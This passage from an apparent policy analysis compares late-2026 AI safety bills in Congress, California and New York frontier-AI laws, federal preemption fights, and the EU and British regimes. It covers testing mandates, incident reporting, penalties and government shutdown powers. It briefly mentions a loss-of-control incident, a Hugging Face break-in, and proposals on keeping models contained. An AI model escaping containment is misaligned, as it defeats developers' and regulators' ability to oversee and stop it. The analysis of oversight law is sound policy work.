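SAFE does the most to address dangers that arise before release because it covers internal use directly. FRONTIER would at least have required OpenAI to report a loss of control such as the Hugging Face break-in. After that incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language to FRONTIER on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

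FRONTIER, the July bill, would make more information public than the present system does. Companies would have to publish risk assessments and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed. But the secret framework under the June order would stay secret. The bill also gives employees no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

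All three main bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter to Anthropic. A president could still press the regulator to favour one company. FRONTIER's hearings and time limits would restrain such pressure. State attorneys general who opted in could also seek penalties if federal officials declined to, which they could not do under the TikTok law.

The penalties might not deter a large company. In the earlier example, a 30-day test cost Northfield a net $40 million. A fine of $1 million a day for a single violation would take 40 days to reach that sum, so a company that needed only a month's head start could save money by breaking the law and paying the fine. SAFE's liability for harm would make a violation more expensive.

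### What happened in the Senate

Senators spent much of September 2026 trying to write a bill before the elections. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bipartisan safety bill might appear within a week. A draft then emerged that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, were involved in talks on AI legislation that autumn.

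*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 Congress had almost no chance left to act before the elections. Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had an AI kill switch bill, Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

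On September 29, the day six companies signed the Accord, one senator blocked a bill that would have made government review compulsory. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no member objects. The bill was probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a year earlier. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a "nascent consensus" that testing could not remain optional for the most advanced models.

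### The state laws and the fight over preemption

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier AI. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

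SB 53 requires a company to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any before releasing a model.

The first public dispute over the law shows how much compliance depends on the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. A company that loses such a dispute can rewrite the passage. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to influence AI rules well beyond the state.

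New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the text with SB 53's wording. The final law omits the ban. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, and caps fines for repeated violations at $3 million. It doesn't require outside testing before release either.

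The Trump administration has tried to stop states from writing such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a December 2025 executive order and March 2026 recommendations to Congress as part of the administration's effort to remove obstacles to AI. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue a state, but preemption normally requires an act of Congress.

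The June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the July bill targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws in particular. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. So far the state rules are similar enough that one framework could satisfy most of them, though a company that must satisfy several states would have a legitimate complaint if their rules conflicted.

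Timing was another weakness of the July bill. Its main duties on large developers would begin a year after it became law. If its override of state rules had applied immediately, companies would have been free of those rules for months before the federal ones took effect.

None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Rep. Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The states may have helped cause this shift. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* treats the passage of Illinois's SB 315 as a sign that opponents of federal rules had miscalculated.

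### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American law in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

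The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly require outside testing. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice, which commits them to using independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance another way.

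Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers show that a legislature can let officials inspect and withdraw a model without requiring a license for every release. After four months, it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them or how well they will work in a serious dispute.

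Britain's law is weaker, although its testers are more experienced. Its AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not brought a bill to Parliament. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter (December 2026).

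### The outlook after the elections

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. SAFE and MONITOR appeared a month before that date, so they are mostly starting points for negotiation in the next Congress. But Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

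From January, Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing, so a testing bill will be much more likely to win committee approval. It could still fail in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, but overriding a presidential veto would take dozens more Republican votes.

Companies disagree about which law they want, which may slow legislation. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and said it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Less than two months later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for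 the government to have the power to block training as well as releases. Lawmakers could reasonably ask Anthropic to put that request into bill text.

The president might accept an emergency shutdown power more easily than compulsory tests, because it would give the government another option without delaying ordinary launches. He would have less reason to like FRONTIER's hearings and its limits on other federal powers. Congress could attach the CAISI bill to a larger bill that the president wants to sign.

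A stronger law would probably require a compromise over state AI laws, which the White House wants to limit. The September Senate draft offered such limits in return for a federal power to block unsafe models. Democrats have since removed this preemption of state laws from their bills, and with control of both houses they will find it easier to refuse. They may still have to offer some preemption to get the president's signature, perhaps for a few years and only once the federal tests have begun.
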